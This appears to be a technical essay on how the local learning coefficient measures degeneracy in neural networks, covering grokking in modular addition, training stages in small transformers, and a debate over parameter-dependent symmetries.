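These counts assume that every change in the quadratic functions the neurons compute affects the outputs on the data, which isn't true for modular addition. The p inputs for each number always add up to 1, so adding a constant to a neuron's first p incoming weights and subtracting it from the other p doesn't change the neuron's output. This extra flat direction lowers each working neuron's contribution by 1/2, so the typical value for ten neurons is 95 instead of 100.

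### Memorising and generalising formulas

To explain grokking, Cullen and colleagues compare a formula for memorising solutions with one for generalising solutions. In the memorising regime, the incoming weights stay at their random initial values and the outgoing weights fit the training labels. For widths above 2p − 1 but far below p², they find

p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2

For the generalising solution, they use K(3p − 1)/2.

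For the paper's main experiment, where p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give a λ between 2,782.5 and 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising. λ should therefore rise when the network starts to generalise, but the paper describes grokking as a fall in λ.

The memorising formula freezes the incoming weights, so it gives a weight-refined coefficient for one third of the network, while the generalising formula lets every weight vary. The difference between their results is therefore weak evidence about which solution is more degenerate.

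The generalising value is also too high for this experiment. The network trains on 40 per cent of the 2,809 possible pairs of numbers, with 53 outputs per pair, so the training loss depends on about 59,500 output values. Small weight changes can alter these values in at most about 59,500 independent ways, which limits λ at a typical solution to half that number, or about 29,800. A memorising network with all its 162,816 weights free could be close to this limit. A generalising solution can have a lower λ, but only if it is more degenerate than typical. Cullen and colleagues call their formula a reference value and warn that the trained network's λ may be lower.

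### A symmetry that comes from the algorithm

The extra degeneracy could come from silent or duplicate neurons, or from the algorithm the network has learned. Cullen and colleagues cite Neel Nanda and colleagues, who found that a small transformer uses waves to do modular addition. A quadratic network can use the same method.

Let ω be a whole multiple of 2π/p. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights are cos(ωa + φ) for the first number a and cos(ωb + ψ) for the second number b, and its outgoing weight for each answer c is cos(ωc + φ + ψ). When the neuron squares its input, the result includes the product of the two incoming waves. Multiplying by the outgoing weight produces a term proportional to

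cos(ω(a + b − c))

This term is largest when c is the correct answer. The other terms contain φ and ψ, and a group of neurons with suitable phases can cancel them.

Shifting φ by the same amount in every neuron of the group, and shifting the outgoing waves to match, leaves the function unchanged. The useful term stays the same because it does not contain φ. The unwanted terms in each set all rotate by the same angle, so they still add up to zero. We can make the shift as small as we like, and the same argument works for ψ, so each group has two flat directions beyond rescaling.

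*A simple sketch* refers to this kind of symmetry. The sum a + b doesn't change if a goes up by one and b goes down by one. A wave neuron can imitate this change by shifting its phases, which can move continuously even though a and b cannot. Unlike in the circle example, this shift moves the weights.

The phase symmetry and a silent neuron's free incoming weights both create flat directions, and a single value of λ does not distinguish them. Only the phase symmetry arises because the neurons have become organised around a regularity in the task.

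### What happened during grokking

In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, the final LLC estimates rose roughly linearly with both p and the width K, as their formula predicts. They infer that a wider network is not just a small network with redundant neurons added. If it were, they reason, every width would give the same LLC.

But redundant neurons can also produce a linear increase. If every additional neuron is silent with non-zero incoming weights, each adds p/2 to λ, or 26.5 when p = 53. A working neuron adds 79 by their formula. The slopes differ by a factor of about three, so precise estimates could distinguish the two cases, but the available estimates are not precise enough. Cullen and colleagues found that estimates for a single trained model changed by orders of magnitude when they varied γ and the sampler's step size, so they keep these settings fixed and rely on trends instead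 of absolute values.

They also followed the LLC through training, averaging 100 runs with different random seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum early. The LLC estimate rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. The estimate followed generalisation closely even though it used only the training data. The same pattern appeared for other values of p, widths and training settings.

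After both accuracies levelled off, the LLC estimate kept falling before it plateaued. Total curvature began to rise over the same period. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the internal representation without changing the learned classifier.

A change in symmetry could most easily be mistaken for new learning during that late fall. Weight decay attracts networks to symmetric states, as we saw earlier, so it could have been silencing or merging neurons that the network no longer needed. It could also have been removing remnants of the memorised solution, which would be a more interesting change. Counting the silent and duplicate neurons at each checkpoint would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a count.

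Training runs with higher learning rates had lower LLC peaks and a smaller average gap between training and validation accuracy. Cullen and colleagues suggest that higher learning rates steer training away from complex memorising solutions. But higher learning rates also increase the attraction to symmetric states, so the lower peaks are consistent with either explanation.

### Stages in small transformers

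The best-known evidence that LLC changes accompany learning in language models comes from Hoogland and colleagues, who looked for changes in behaviour or structure within each of the five training stages of their two-layer transformer:

| Stage | Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Uses position and learns common short sequences |
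| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | None identified |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs that Hoogland and colleagues trained. They set the stage boundaries using only the LLC curve, so the match with independently measured changes is good evidence that the curve carries information about development. They conclude that degeneracy and development are closely linked, but leave the question of whether one causes the other to future work.

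The match in timing also doesn't show what changed the LLC. The estimate fell during LM3, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that this may be related to interaction between heads. The model has no hidden layers of neurons, so dead or merged neurons can't be responsible, but attention heads have their own versions of these symmetries.

Under the idealised conditions used earlier, a head of this size that uses all its dimensions contributes 15,360 to λ. If its value and output matrices are both zero, the head outputs nothing, so its queries and keys have no effect and it contributes only 3,968. Output weight can also shift between two heads with the same attention pattern, as it can between duplicate neurons. If a head's attention scores are all zero, switching from one factorisation to another can change λ by up to 128 without changing the function.

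These figures shouldn't be matched directly to the published curve, because the estimates for the whole model are a tiny fraction of its parameter count. The figures show only that λ can fall substantially while the function changes little or not at all.

The estimate could also have fallen without any such change in λ. With the settings Hoogland and colleagues used, nβ is about 22 and γ is 100, so a direction with curvature below about 4.6 contributes less than half its true amount. If the weights moved along their orbits, more directions could fall below that level. The checkpoints are also not minima of the loss, and a sampler that finds lower losses nearby will return a lower estimate. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates with strong localisation, but they regard why the method works away from minima as an open theoretical problem.

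### When normalisation gains go to zero

Their second model, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters, offers a more specific explanation for a falling LLC. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to fit new linear functions from examples in its input. The LLC then fell markedly over two stages, which lasted until step 320,000.

During these stages, many gains in the final normalisation layer went to zero, as did weights in the unembedding, the matrix that produces the prediction. The prediction came to depend on only a few coordinates. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, because many weights then had little effect on the output.

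The conjecture is plausible, but the effect depends on how the network switches a coordinate off. Suppose the unembedding has q outputs. As with the linear neuron earlier, a zero gain with non-zero unembedding weights adds 1/2 to λ, while a non-zero gain with zero unembedding weights adds q/2, even though the function is the same in both cases.

Over these stages, the model's performance kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. The fall in the LLC therefore coincided with a change in the model's behaviour, although the collapse of the gains may have contributed to the fall separately.

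Curvature alone doesn't explain these results. For part of the second stage, the LLC estimate rose while curvature fell, and later the estimate fell while curvature rose. Curvature measurements also missed three of the four boundaries that showed up in the LLC estimates. The estimator therefore detected something that the usual flatness measures do not, even if it did not return the true λ.

### The dispute over parameter-dependent symmetries

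Hoogland considers parameter-dependent symmetries the interesting ones. On this view, which draws on a master's thesis by Liam Carroll, a network changes its effective number of parameters by gaining or losing these symmetries, so training is a kind of internal model selection that trades accuracy against simplicity. Hoogland's greatest doubt is whether a theory of Bayesian inference applies to gradient descent.

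Lucius Bushnaq, lead author on the degeneracy and interpretability paper discussed earlier, doubts a related idea. In physics, every continuous symmetry of a system's action has a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum. Gradient descent with very small steps has similar conserved quantities. For example, if a ReLU neuron has one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight q, then w² − q² stays constant throughout training without weight decay.

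In an online post, *PSA*, Bushnaq argues that these conserved quantities are mostly boring because they depend only on the network's position along a flat valley, and neighbouring networks in the valley behave the same way. Bushnaq suspects that the conserved quantities of parameter-dependent symmetries are no more revealing.

This is consistent with Hoogland's position, because a conserved quantity gives the network's place along a flat direction, whereas λ depends on how many flat directions there are and how steeply the loss rises in the others. But when the product of an attention head's query and key matrices is zero, their conserved quantity can determine which factorisation of that product the head reaches, and therefore its λ. The resulting difference in λ comes from the initial weights, so in this case Bushnaq's scepticism applies to λ as well.

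In a reply to *PSA*, one commenter defends parameter-dependent symmetries on the grounds that they can change during training, giving dead neurons, always-active neurons and movable kinks as examples. Another commenter dismisses this kind of symmetry as "boring, spurious things" and, as a rule of thumb, would ignore any information that depends on the activation function being exactly ReLU. This commenter sees more promise in symmetries of the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn.

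The rule of thumb is useful for dead neurons. If a ReLU neuron's input z is always below −20, the neuron is dead and its weights are free. A swish neuron, which computes z/(1 + e^(−z)), would still produce an output on the same inputs, though never larger than about 0.00000004 in size. Its weights therefore have a tiny effect, and the true λ can be higher. If the outgoing weights are of ordinary size, detecting the difference would take hundreds of trillions of examples. Neither neuron does anything useful, and the difference in λ depends on a detail of the activation function.

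The rule doesn't account for duplicate neurons or neurons with zero outgoing weights, which create flat directions with almost any activation function. One way to tell whether those directions reflect learning is to check whether they depend on the task's structure. If we replaced the modular addition table with a table of random answers, a network trained on it could still contain both kinds of neuron, but it could not have the phase symmetry because there would be no periodic rule to learn.
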